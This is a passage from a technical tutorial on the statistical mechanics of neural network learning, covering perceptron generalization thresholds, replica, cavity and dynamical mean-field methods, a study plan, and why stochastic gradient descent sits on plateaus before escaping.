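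Above the threshold, someone with unlimited computing time could find the teacher by testing every student. For N = 100, that means about 10^30 tests. Practical training has to improve a student gradually, and it can get stuck.

A noisy version of the model shows how. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes a training procedure that flips weights at random and favours flips that reduce the number of training errors, but sometimes accepts one that increases it. If the noise is strong and the examples are numerous enough to make up for it, only one parameter matters: x, the number of examples per weight divided by the noise level. In the long run the procedure visits students at overlap R with a frequency proportional to

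exp(N·[s(R) − x·ε(R)]).

The bracket is always zero at the teacher. Below x = 1.69, it is higher for a group of mediocre students, so training spends nearly all its time among them. Above 1.69, the teacher has the highest value, but the mediocre group remains a local peak until x = 2.08.

At x = 1.8, the bracket is −0.031 at the mediocre peak, near R = 0.63, and falls to −0.065 near R = 0.95 before rising to zero at the teacher. To reach the teacher, the student has to pass through overlaps that training visits less often than the peak by a factor of e^(0.034N), which is about 30 for N = 100 and about 10^15 for N = 1,000. Training soon undoes nearly every small flip towards the teacher, because there are so many more mediocre students to return to.

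Physicists call such a state metastable. Clean steam can likewise stay a vapour somewhat below 100 °C until a large enough droplet happens to form. Kinzel also mentions hysteresis, in which the outcome depends on where the system started. A student that begins at the teacher's weights stays there even when x is too low for those weights to be the most stable state. In *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, Seung reports that simulations agree with the approximate theory numerically when the noise is strong and qualitatively when it is weak.

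Lucibello and Malatesta calculate that, without noise, the metastable state lasts from α = 1.245 to about 1.492. Barbier and colleagues connected its end to an algorithm called generalized approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and of its uncertainty. In the limit of large N, the algorithm finds the teacher only if α exceeds about 1.493. They call the range between the two thresholds the hard phase, because the examples determine the rule there but the algorithm does not find it. In 2017 they knew of no efficient algorithm that did better there, and they tended to conjecture that none exists. They report that Györgyi had already calculated 1.493 without attaching any meaning to it, and that later work argued that metastable states last at least until 1.628.

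The gap is wider for a related rule, in which the teacher outputs yes if its weighted sum is far enough from zero in either direction. With the cutoff set so that both answers are equally common, Barbier and colleagues find that even the best possible student does no better than chance until α = 1, where its error drops to zero. Message passing needs α = 1.566. An ordinary network with two hidden layers needed many more examples and learned the rule only approximately.

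Some training methods show no jump on the original problem. *Active online learning in the binary perceptron problem* (2019) reports that the error of many practical algorithms falls only in proportion to 1/α, so it never reaches zero with a finite number of examples per weight. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) describes training a binary perceptron indirectly, by adjusting continuous parameters that govern the binary weights. With this method, the transition to perfect generalization was continuous, and training took longest near α = 1.7.

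Counting survivors tells us about a typical student that fits the data, but training may produce an atypical one. In the random-label problem, for example, efficient algorithms find fits when α is small, although Gong and Li proved that nearly all fits are isolated. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) proposed that the algorithms end up in rare regions where many fits lie close together.

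The perceptron's jump also comes from adding data, and enlarging the model does not produce it. With 1,500 examples, α is 1.5 if teacher and student have 1,000 weights each, but only 0.75 if they have 2,000. Enlarging both networks while keeping the training set fixed therefore eliminates perfect generalization, whereas in the published plots of emergent abilities the larger models succeed.

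## Replica, cavity and dynamical mean-field methods, and how to learn them

The binary perceptron's threshold of 1.245 came from the replica method, one of three techniques used in most calculations of this kind. Physicists developed all three for spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact through fixed random couplings. A large random system behaves almost the same way for nearly every draw of its randomness, so a few averages can describe it.

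| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | How the examples arise, and which students count as fitting them | The typical number of fitting students and their overlap with the teacher |
| Cavity | The same | The same, and often an algorithm for one particular training set |
| Dynamical mean-field theory | The same, plus a training algorithm and starting weights | Loss and overlaps at each moment of training |

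The replica and cavity methods do not model how the student learns. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) notes that several algorithms for the binary perceptron find students that generalize better than the replica method predicts for typical students.

### The replica method on the binary perceptron

Let Z be the number of students that fit all αN examples. The aim is again to average ln Z, because rare training sets distort the average of Z itself. Since Z is a sum over 2^N students, its logarithm is hard to average. The replica method gets around this with the identity

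⟨ln Z⟩ = limit of (⟨Z^n⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0,

where the angle brackets mean an average over training sets. It holds because Z^n = e^(n·ln Z), which is about 1 + n·ln Z when n is small. Suppose Z is 1 for half of all training sets and 100 for the other half. The average of ln Z is then 2.303. The right-hand side gives 2.356 at n = 0.01 and 2.308 at n = 0.001, while the logarithm of the average Z is 3.92.

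Powers are easier to average than logarithms. When n is a whole number, Z^n counts the groups of n students, called replicas, that all fit the same examples. The examples are independent, so a group passes all of them with the probability of passing one, raised to the power αN. For large N, the weighted sums that the teacher and the n students compute on a random input follow a joint bell curve, and its shape depends only on the overlaps between these networks. The overlaps are therefore the order parameters. Let Q be the table of all of them, P(Q) the chance that the whole group passes one example, and e^(N·s(Q)) the number of groups with those overlaps. Then

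⟨Z^n⟩ = sum over Q of exp(N·[s(Q) + α·ln P(Q)]).

For n = 1, the table contains only R, the overlap with the teacher, and the formula reduces to the counting argument that gave a threshold of 1.448.

When N is large, the sum is dominated by the table Q at which the bracket is stationary, called the saddle point. Searching through all possible tables is impractical, so the theorist guesses their form. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that every student has the same overlap R with the teacher and every pair of students has the same overlap q. Here q equals R, because the examples alone cannot distinguish the teacher from any other student that fits them. After this guess, n appears in the formula as an ordinary number, and one can let it go to zero. The typical value of ln Z per weight comes out as

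S = ⟨ln(2cosh(r + √r·z))⟩ − r(1 + R)/2 − α·I(R),

where z is a random number from the standard bell curve and r is an auxiliary quantity. R and r take the values at which S is stationary. I(R) measures how uncertain the next label is. If a fraction p of the surviving students would answer yes to an input, the uncertainty is the binary entropy of p, and I(R) is the average of this over inputs. It falls from ln 2 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1.

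At R = 0.7, r is about 1.6, the first two terms add up to 0.486, and I(R) is 0.390, so the mediocre students run out near α = 0.486/0.390 ≈ 1.245. The earlier calculation, which used the average of Z, gave 0.423/0.292 ≈ 1.45. For a typical training set, each new example eliminates a larger share of the students than the average of Z suggests.

Two steps have no general justification. The first extends a formula derived for positive integers n to values near n = 0, where it need not hold. The second takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order. *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) gives this exchange of limits as the reason the method is heuristic.

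Its predictions still have a good record. Mathematicians later proved the result for the binary perceptron by other means, and Scardecchia mentions similar confirmation for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a spin glass in which every pair of spins interacts. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) also credits the method with giving the error itself, whereas much of standard learning theory gives only a bound on it.

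For larger networks, the theory's predictions often have not yet been proved. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) used replicas to study networks with one hidden layer whose width grows with the number of inputs. They predict a discontinuous transition at which the student's hidden weights begin to align with the teacher's. They call their formulas heuristic and checked them against random sampling of students and a message-passing algorithm. For some targets, the training methods they tried either missed the better solution or took exponentially longer to find it as the number of inputs grew.

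### When replica symmetry fails

Replica symmetry assumes that the students that fit form a single group. If they form separate clusters, two students from the same cluster overlap more than two from different clusters, and a single value of q cannot describe both. One-step replica symmetry breaking allows two values. Each further step adds a level of clusters within clusters, and full replica symmetry breaking, which Giorgio Parisi introduced, has infinitely many levels. Scardecchia notes that it gives the exact solution of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

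A calculation that wrongly assumes replica symmetry can give impossible results. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida made this assumption when they estimated how many random labels a binary perceptron can store, and got 4/π (about 1.27) per weight. But a binary weight holds only one bit, so the limit cannot exceed 1. Scardecchia gives the now accepted value as 0.833.

Assuming replica symmetry is safest when the student has the same form as the teacher and makes the right assumptions about it, as in the calculation above. *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* treats a student with fewer inputs than its teacher, so the student cannot copy the rule, and the missing inputs act like noise. The analysis starts from the symmetric solution and adds corrections from one step of replica symmetry breaking. Language models are closer to this case, since nobody knows of a teacher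 they could match exactly.

Scardecchia recommends checking whether the saddle point is stable against small changes in Q that break the symmetry, whether the results respect physical limits, and whether they agree with simulations. In *Reentrance and temperature chaos in the p-spin Ising spin glass*, Nishimori (2026) thoroughly checks results for a magnet whose spins interact in groups of three or more, and in which cooling can destroy magnetic order. Nishimori confirmed that the competing solutions were stable near the point where the phases meet. The formula for the curvature of the phase boundary gave 0.043330 for groups of three, and a direct numerical calculation gave 0.04333. A separate replica calculation supported a further prediction, that a small change in temperature rearranges the spins completely. By Nishimori's rough estimate, this effect appears only in systems of 10,000 to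 100,000 spins or more, so a smaller simulation could wrongly seem to refute the theory.

### The cavity method: adding one weight

The cavity method avoids the strange limit n → 0. It adds one weight to a perceptron with N weights, along with a new random input for each example. Each example pulls the new weight towards +1 or −1 with a strength of about 1/√N. The αN pulls add up to a field of order 1. Measured in the teacher's direction, this field is r + √r·z, where r is the part that points towards the teacher's value and √r·z is the random part. Averaged over all surviving students, the new weight's agreement with the teacher's is then tanh(r + √r·z).

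In a large network the new weight is no different from the others, so its expected agreement has to equal the overlap R:

R = ⟨tanh(r + √r·z)⟩.

Adding one more example in the same way gives a second equation, for r in terms of R and α. These two equations are the same conditions that make S stationary in the replica calculation. This agreement between two very different arguments is good evidence for both, although they share the assumption that the students form a single cluster.

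The system's reaction to the new weight needs careful treatment. The weight shifts all the others slightly, and those shifts affect it in turn. Each of the N contributions to this feedback is only about 1/N, but together they can have an effect of order one. The method therefore computes the state of the system without the new weight, whose absence is the "cavity", and then adds the system's response to the weight.

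For a single training set, the same equations become an algorithm called message passing. The algorithm repeatedly passes estimates between weights and examples, leaving out of each estimate what the recipient has just contributed so that it doesn't come back as new information. Generalized approximate message passing, which finds the teacher above α = 1.493, is a version for densely connected systems. *Spin Glasses* (2025) explains that the cavity method relies on connections being locally tree-like or on loops having little effect. These conditions fail on an ordinary three-dimensional lattice, where the equations are only approximate.

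### Dynamical mean-field theory: one weight with noise and memory

Dynamical mean-field theory applies the same reasoning to the whole history of a system. Blumenthal (2025), in *Building Intuition for Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, starts with a model that has an exact solution. It has N quantities x_i, and each changes at a rate equal to the sum of A_ij·x_j over all the others. The couplings A_ij are random, with a typical size of σ/√N, and A_ij = −A_ji. For large N, every x_i follows the same effective equation:

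dx/dt = Φ(t) − σ²·∫ ν(t − t′)·x(t′) dt′, with t′ running from 0 to t.

Φ is random noise that represents the influence of the rest of the system. The integral is a memory term, because x's past affects the other quantities, which then affect x. The correlation function C(t, s), the average product of x at two times, sets the strength of the noise. The response function ν, which describes how much a small push at one time changes x later, determines the memory term. Since x is a typical member of the system, averaging over solutions of the equation must reproduce the C and ν used in it. In this model, ν(t) = J₁(2σt)/(σt), where J₁ is a Bessel function, so ν oscillates and slowly decays.

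Blumenthal warns against treating the sum of A_ij·x_j as pure noise, which loses the memory term. Because A_ij = −A_ji, the exact system keeps the average of x² constant. Without the memory term, the equation predicts that this average grows to 2.3 times its initial value by t = 1/σ and to 11 times by t = 2/σ.

In a neural network, the theory replaces millions of weights with one effective weight, whose many possible histories represent the different weights in the network. The memory term matters when training reuses examples, because an example that has already moved the weights will act on them again. When every step uses fresh examples, the theory often reduces to ordinary differential equations for a few overlaps. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, traces this approach to work by David Saad and Sara Solla in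 the 1990s.

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) extended the theory to deep networks that learn features. In a very wide layer, the neurons behave like independent draws from one random process. The order parameters are tables called kernels, which record how similar the layer's activations are for any two examples at any two training times. A second set of kernels does the same for the gradients. To solve the equations, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, sample neurons from them, recompute the kernels from the sample, and repeat. They also trained image classifiers of different widths while holding the strength of feature learning fixed, and found that the loss curves and kernels were similar across widths. The method requires a lot of computation because the kernels are large. With 100 examples and 100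 time points, one kernel has 100 million entries.

In *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, Clark (2026) applied these methods to the activity of trained Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recall them from partial or corrupted versions. The older theory of their final states predicts that all memories vanish suddenly once the network stores more than about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Clark solved the dynamical equations and found that above this limit the network still comes close to the right pattern for a while before drifting away, and that recall over time gets worse gradually. A theory of final states can therefore predict a jump that someone observing the system for a limited time would not see.

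These equations have now been proved for many algorithms. *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method* (Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues, 2026) turned the physicists' cavity argument into a proof that covers gradient descent and approximate message passing. Earlier proofs used different techniques.

Even a proved limit can leave out the event of interest. In the case Rangriz considers, the starting weights are random and the target has an information exponent of at least two, so the student has almost no signal to follow at first. In the limit of infinite size N, the student's overlap with the target stays at exactly zero. The early training dynamics appear only in fluctuations of about 1/√N, which need a separate equation with noise.

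### What to study, and in what order

The necessary mathematics is multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability, especially bell curves in many dimensions. Laplace's method is also essential: it approximates the integral of e^(N·f) by the value at the maximum of f. Dynamical mean-field theory requires differential equations too. A physics degree is not necessary. A sensible order of study is:

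1. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, which introduce entropy, phase transitions and weighted sums like Z to readers without physics. They do not cover the replica or cavity methods.
2. Blumenthal's tutorial, which solves the linear model exactly, derives the same result with the cavity method in six steps, and then treats an ecological model that has no exact solution.
3. The 2025 lecture notes by Lucibello and Malatesta, for the replica method on perceptrons. Scardecchia's thesis has a shorter outline of the method in four stages.
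4. *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* by Engel and Van den Broeck, for teacher-student models, and *Information, Physics, and Computation* by Mézard and Montanari, for message passing.
5. Pérez Castillo (2026), in *Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices*, for practice. These lecture notes apply the replica and cavity methods to one family of problems, with exercises and a good deal of deliberate repetition.

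*Spin Glass Theory and Beyond* by Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro is the classic account of symmetry breaking, and is easier to read after these.

A good first exercise uses a binary perceptron with 20 weights, which has only 1,048,576 possible students, so a computer can test them all. The reader adds examples one at a time, counts the students that still fit every example, and repeats this with many training sets. If Z is that count, its average should approximately follow the counting formula from the previous section, and the average of ln Z should lie below the logarithm of the average of Z. A second exercise is to simulate Blumenthal's linear model with a few hundred variables and compare the correlation between two times with J₁(2σt)/(σt), where t is the time between them. Repeating the calculation without the memory term shows how large an error the omission causes.

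Beginners working with replicas often look for a maximum where the right solution is a minimum. A group of n replicas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is negative when n is between 0 and 1, so terms that depend on the pairs change sign. Another common mistake is to stop at the symmetric solution because it gives a plausible curve. Gardner and Derrida's value of 1.27, for example, exceeds the limit of one bit per weight.

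### Derivations with AI assistants

Researchers now use language models for much of this algebra. In *Physical interpretation of spin-glass models with correlated disorder* (2026), the author posed the questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 proposed explanations and worked out derivations. The author then checked every step independently and sent errors back to the models to correct. For *Glauber dynamics of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin-glass model* (2026), Claude helped to derive a dynamical cavity theory by analysing many proposals, and ran the simulations. *Polynomial-time classical algorithms for mean-field models up to the glass transition* (2026) acknowledges "substantial interactions" with language models in developing its results.

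These accounts describe projects that succeeded, so they don't show how often such derivations go wrong. They do suggest that checking now takes more work than algebra. A learner can ask an assistant for replica and cavity derivations of the same result and compare them, but both may rest on the same mistaken assumption. Simulations and simple limits are better tests. For example, setting α to zero in the formula for S should give R = 0 and S = ln 2, because all 2^N students in the model remain possible when there are no examples.

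### Whether the effort pays

The clearest practical benefits so far have come in small models and the choice of training settings. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), Thériault used replica calculations on small memory networks to design a penalty term that made training on real data much more stable. Thériault also found that the trained weights of a small network correspond to a saddle point of a larger one, and used this to speed up training. In *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023), Bordelon and colleagues used dynamical mean-field theory to explain a way of scaling image networks that lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a wider and deeper one.

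Sceptics argue that learning these methods rarely helps with research on current language models, and the record so far mostly supports them. Researchers found the scaling laws, GPT-3's jump in arithmetic and the loss thresholds of Du and colleagues by training and testing models, without replica calculations. The methods also need a precise description of the data and a known order parameter, and neither is available for language. Someone who wants to measure abilities in large models will probably gain more from running experiments and learning enough theory to read the papers critically. The first two items on the reading list cover about that much theory.

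The calculation is most useful for finding out whether a jump becomes sharper as a system grows, or whether a solution exists that training fails to reach. Experiments at a few sizes can suggest an answer to the first question, but they are poor evidence on the second, because a failed training run looks the same whether or not a solution exists.

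## Why stochastic gradient descent sits on a plateau and then escapes

Training on the binary perceptron can get stuck because the path to the teacher's weights goes through states that training rarely visits. Many networks stall for the simpler reason that the loss is almost flat around their random starting weights. On average, training moves the weights in the right direction from the first step, but so slowly that the loss barely falls. The weights then move faster, and the loss drops within a small fraction of the run.

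### One hidden direction

In a single-index model, each input x is a list of d random numbers from the standard bell curve, and the label depends on only one direction in that d-dimensional space:

y = f(w*·x).

The hidden direction w* has length 1. In the simplest case, the student is given the function f and trains only a direction w, also of length 1, to match w*. The overlap is m = w·w*. At a random start, m has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.01 for d = 10,000.

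The strength of the early signal depends on f. Let z = w*·x. If f(z) = z, the label correlates with z. If f(z) = z², the label has no correlation with z, because z and −z give the same label, but it correlates with z². The function f(z) = z³ − 3z correlates with neither. Its correlation with z vanishes because z·z³ and z·3z both average 3 and cancel. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, call the order of the first correlation the information exponent, k. It is 1 for z, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. Small changes to f can matter a great deal, since removing the 3z term from z³ − 3z lowers the exponent to 1.

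The exact definition uses the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another under the bell curve. Any reasonable f is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, and k is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight. If teacher and student both contain the polynomial of degree j, those two parts have correlation m^j. While m is small, the term m^k therefore dominates the change in the loss. Its slope is proportional to m^(k−1), so in suitable units of time the overlap grows as

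dm/dt = m^(k−1).

With m₀ for the overlap at the start, the solutions are:

| k | Overlap at time t | Time to reach m = 0.5, d = 100 | Time to reach m = 0.5, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₀ + t | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 2 | m₀·e^t | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | m₀/(1 − m₀t) | 8 | 98 |

For k = 3, the overlap would reach 1 at time 9 when d = 100 and at time 99 when d = 10,000. The student takes 8 of those 9 time units, or 98 of the 99, to reach an overlap of 0.5. (The full equation slows down again near m = 1, but this slowdown does not lengthen as d grows.) With f(z) = z³ − 3z, the loss is proportional to 1 − m³, so early progress is even harder to see in the loss than in the overlap. At time 90 with d = 10,000, the overlap has grown tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, while the loss has fallen by 0.1%.

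This drop gets sharper as d grows. Going from m = 0.1 to m = 0.5 always takes 8 time units when k = 3, but the whole run takes about √d. The rise therefore fills 8% of the run at d = 10,000 and 0.8% at d = 1,000,000. With time measured as a fraction of the run, the overlap has a true jump in the limit of infinite d. This jump arises because a single solution improves throughout the run at a rate that depends on how good it already is, whereas in a first-order transition a second solution overtakes the first.

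For odd k, the sign of the initial overlap also matters. A student that starts with a negative overlap moves towards zero and stalls there, so Ben Arous and colleagues assume a positive initial overlap, which a random starting direction has with probability one half.

### Why noise makes the wait longer

The equation above uses the exact gradient of the loss. In online training, each step estimates that gradient from one fresh example. The estimate has a useful part of size about m^(k−1) along w*, plus random noise of size about 1 in each of the d directions, which gives the noise a total length of about √d.

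A step of size η therefore adds about η·m^(k−1) to the overlap on average. It also moves w sideways by about η√d. When the algorithm rescales w to length 1, this sideways movement reduces the overlap by about η²·d·m/2. The student makes progress only if it gains more than it loses, which requires

η < 2m^(k−2)/d.

At the start m is about 1/√d, so the largest useful step is of order d^(−k/2), and one unit of time takes about d^(k/2) steps. For k above 2, the plateau lasts about d^((k−2)/2) units of time. Multiplying the two gives

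d^(k/2) · d^((k−2)/2) = d^(k−1) examples.

For k = 3 that is about 10,000 examples when d = 100 and 100 million when d = 10,000, ignoring constants.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that online training needs about d examples for k = 1, d·log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for larger k, up to logarithmic factors. Once the overlap is clearly above zero, about d further examples are enough for any k. In one simulation with d = 3,000 and f(z) = z³ − 3z, they used 90 million examples, nearly all of them on the plateau, and four runs took visibly different paths across it. When they started at m = 0.5 instead, 1.5 million examples were more than enough and the runs almost coincided.

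A student can take larger steps as its overlap grows. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this in a short signal-to-noise derivation. If the step size is always optimal, the growth rate is proportional to m^(2k−3)/d, which again gives d^(k−1) examples. The plateau then takes up even more of the run. For k = 3, the student uses 97% of its examples before reaching m = 0.5 when d = 100, and 99.97% when d = 10,000.

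Large steps from the beginning do not help. Rangriz studied steps of order 1/d, which are too large by the rule above when k is at least 3. For those k, the training dynamics pull the overlap back towards zero whenever it moves away. For k = 2, they can either pull it back towards zero or push it away, depending in the example f(z) = z² on the step size and the label noise.

These calculations rely on simplifications such as rescaling the weights after every step, but Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that standard stochastic gradient descent also needs at least about d^(k−1) examples for a broad class of networks. They compare the plateau to a random walk in which the weights move with almost no preferred direction, so their overlap with w* stays near 1/√d. The student stalls only because noise drowns out the signal,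 not because it is in a bad local minimum. The proof covers updates on single examples, but they expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps and not the number of examples.

### Several hidden directions

A multi-index model has a label that depends on a few hidden directions instead of one. Suppose the inputs are d bits, each +1 or −1, and compare two targets that use the same four unknown bits:

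- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁z₂z₃z₄

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, explain why the longer formula, called a staircase, is far easier to learn than the product alone. The bit z₁ correlates with the label, so the network finds it quickly. The product z₁z₂ equals z₂ where z₁ = +1 and −z₂ where z₁ = −1. A network that already responds to z₁ can tell these cases apart, which makes z₂ about as easy to find as z₁ was. Then z₃ becomes easy, and then z₄. The product alone has no such intermediate steps, so the network has to find all four bits together. The staircase takes about d steps and the product about d³. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is a hundred steps against a million. A kernel method, whose features are fixed, needs about d⁴ examples for either.

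Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by a target's leap, which is the largest number of new bits that any term adds to those already found when the terms are taken in the order that makes learning easiest. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the product. For Gaussian inputs, the count also includes the degree of each Hermite polynomial, so the leap equals the information exponent when there is one hidden direction. They conjecture that online training takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1.

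In one experiment with d = 100, a network of 300 neurons was trained on a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. Each product contained all the bits of the one before, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The test error fell in separate steps with plateaus between them, and the four terms took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ updates to learn.

An easier term in the target can therefore remove most of a plateau. Learning a product of six bits takes about d⁵ steps. If the label also contains the product of three of those bits, learning takes only about d² steps. For d = 100, that is 10,000 steps instead of 10 billion. The general rule is still a conjecture, and it allows for rare exceptions in which the terms' coefficients happen to cancel. Abbe and colleagues proved the rule for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, on two-layer networks trained one layer at a time.

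The lowest exponent alone can also mislead. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2025) studies a sum of P functions, each depending on its own hidden direction, with terms of degree 2 and of some higher degree L. The degree-2 terms reveal the P-dimensional space that contains the directions, but not the directions themselves. The degree-L terms alone would reveal the directions after about P·d^(L−1) examples. With both, the network first finds the space and then searches only inside it, which takes about d·P^(L−1) examples. With d = 10,000, P = 10 and L = 4, that is 10 million examples instead of 10 trillion, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

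Depth can create a short plateau where a shallow model has none. In *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, Dai and Bruna (2026) stack one single-index model on another, so that the second detects a pattern in the outputs of the first. Even with an information exponent of 1, each layer's overlap grows at a rate proportional to the other's, so both grow exponentially from near zero, like the overlap of a single layer with an exponent of 2. Dai and Bruna proved that about d·log²d examples are enough for both overlaps to become substantial. In their simulations with higher exponents, online training did not learn the target at all.

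### What happens during the flat stretch

The product of k secret bits out of d is called a sparse parity, because its sign depends on whether the number of −1s among the secret bits is even or odd. Identifying only some of the secret bits doesn't help a student predict this product, which is the label. If there are three secret bits and the student picks two correctly and one wrongly, its predictions are no better than a coin flip.

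Very little data is enough to determine the answer. With d = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets of bits, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 25 examples almost always leave only the right set. Finding that set is much harder for algorithms that, like gradient descent, work with noisy averages over the data, because they need on the order of d^k averages.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this problem, including transformers and even single neurons with unusual activation functions. With up to 30 bits and k up to 4, every kind could solve it under suitable settings, though not in every run. In most cases the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. The authors wanted to know whether training was searching blindly until it got lucky, and several measurements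 went against that idea:

- In a million random trials, no network finished much earlier than usual. A blind search is most likely to succeed on its very first guess.
- Networks with the same starting weights but different examples finished at similar times, so the start mattered more than luck with the data.
- Widening the network brought less and less extra speed, although many neurons searching independently should find the answer sooner.

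The average gradient is slightly larger on the secret bits from the start of training. Barak and colleagues show this for a neuron whose weights all start at 1 and which responds only when its inputs sum to more than zero. For a parity of two bits out of 51, their formula gives an average gradient of about 0.056 on each secret bit and about 0.001 on each of the others. The gradient from a single example is far too noisy to show this difference, but averaging over a few thousand examples reveals both secret bits. For k secret bits out of d, the difference shrinks roughly as d^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about d^(k−1) examples.

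Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily during the plateau, while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on random labels. Unlike an overlap with the teacher, it can be calculated without knowing the secret bits.

They also proved that a plateau must occur in an idealized network that multiplies several weighted sums together. For k of 3 or more, the share of training time with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the number of bits grows. But in two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and the activation function z^k, the error declined steadily from the start, without a plateau. With batches of about d^k examples, the secret bits stand out after one step, so the plateau disappears when training is measured in steps, though it remains when training is measured in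 examples.

These problems were small, and training time grew faster than the fitted power law on larger ones. Each run also contained only one parity, while data that mix many parities can produce many separate drops.

### Getting more from the same labels

The figure of d^(k−1) examples applies to plain online training. Damian, Nichani and colleagues reduced it to d^(k/2) by averaging the loss over many directions around the current one before taking its slope, a method called smoothing. Near the start, this averaging reduces the noise more than the signal. In experiments with k = 3, 4 and 5 and d between 256 and 8,192, the number of examples needed grew about as fast as d^(k/2).

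Smoothing alone cannot do better, because with squared error the gradient uses the label only by multiplying it by a function of the input. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty, because for z³ − 3z the raw label is uncorrelated with the low-order signals that would reveal the direction quickly.

Transforming the label can expose those signals. The label z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only if z does, so one can keep the examples with labels above 2, about 2.3% of the total, and average their inputs. With d = 10,000 and no label noise, 440,000 examples leave about 10,000 to average, and the result has an overlap of about 0.92 with the hidden direction. Plain online training needs on the order of 100 million examples.

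*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. For a polynomial, it is 2 if the function is even and 1 otherwise (*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). So a suitable transformation of the label gives every polynomial target an information exponent of at most 2, however high it was originally.

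Gradient descent can find the shortcut without anyone designing it. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch just twice can overcome the limit set by the information exponent for many targets, though some symmetric functions remain hard to learn. The first step shifts the network's output on an example by an amount that depends on the label. The second step multiplies the shifted result by the label again, so the update contains the square and higher powers of the label. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) describes this effect as preprocessing the labels.

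However, the repeated step has to be large enough. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) analyses a method that updates the output layer with learning rate η and then uses the same example to update the first layer. This also puts the squared label into the update. For z³ − 3z, the squared label has an information exponent of 2, but its influence is proportional to η. If η is below about 1/√d, the method needs about d² examples, as if the squared term were absent. Above that threshold, it needs about d/η². With d = 10,000, this means about 100 million examples for η up to 0.01, 1 million at η = 0.1 and 10,000 at η = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

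Tsiolis and colleagues call this a phase transition induced by the learning rate. The number of examples needed starts to fall at the threshold without jumping, so the curve has a kink. Plain online training has no such threshold. The result may also explain why the best known guarantees for gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a fixed dataset still depend on the information exponent, even though this method constantly reuses every example.

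### Which plateaus belong to the task

For z³ − 3z, most of the plateau belongs to the optimizer. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples needed | With d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Online training | d² | 100 million |
| Online training on a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 1 million |
| Batch reuse with a large enough first step | d | 10,000 |
| Exhaustive search through all directions | d | 10,000 |

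Other plateaus come from the task itself. If the generative exponent k* is above 2, no transformation of the label gives an easy signal. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues showed that two broad classes of efficient algorithms then need about d^(k*/2) examples, although exhaustive search still needs only about d. The result for one of the classes rests on an unproved but widely used conjecture. The same researchers also constructed smooth functions with every possible generative exponent. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that heavy label noise creates large gaps between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can find, even for some targets that would otherwise be easy.

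Sparse parity shows that the boundary depends on which algorithms one allows. Without noise, Gaussian elimination quickly finds the secret bits by solving a system of linear equations. With even slight noise that method fails, and researchers believe every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as d raised to a power proportional to k. Barzilai and Shamir add that, even for gradient descent, limits derived from noisy averages can be too pessimistic. Earlier researchers had built an artificial network that learns parities by gradient descent.

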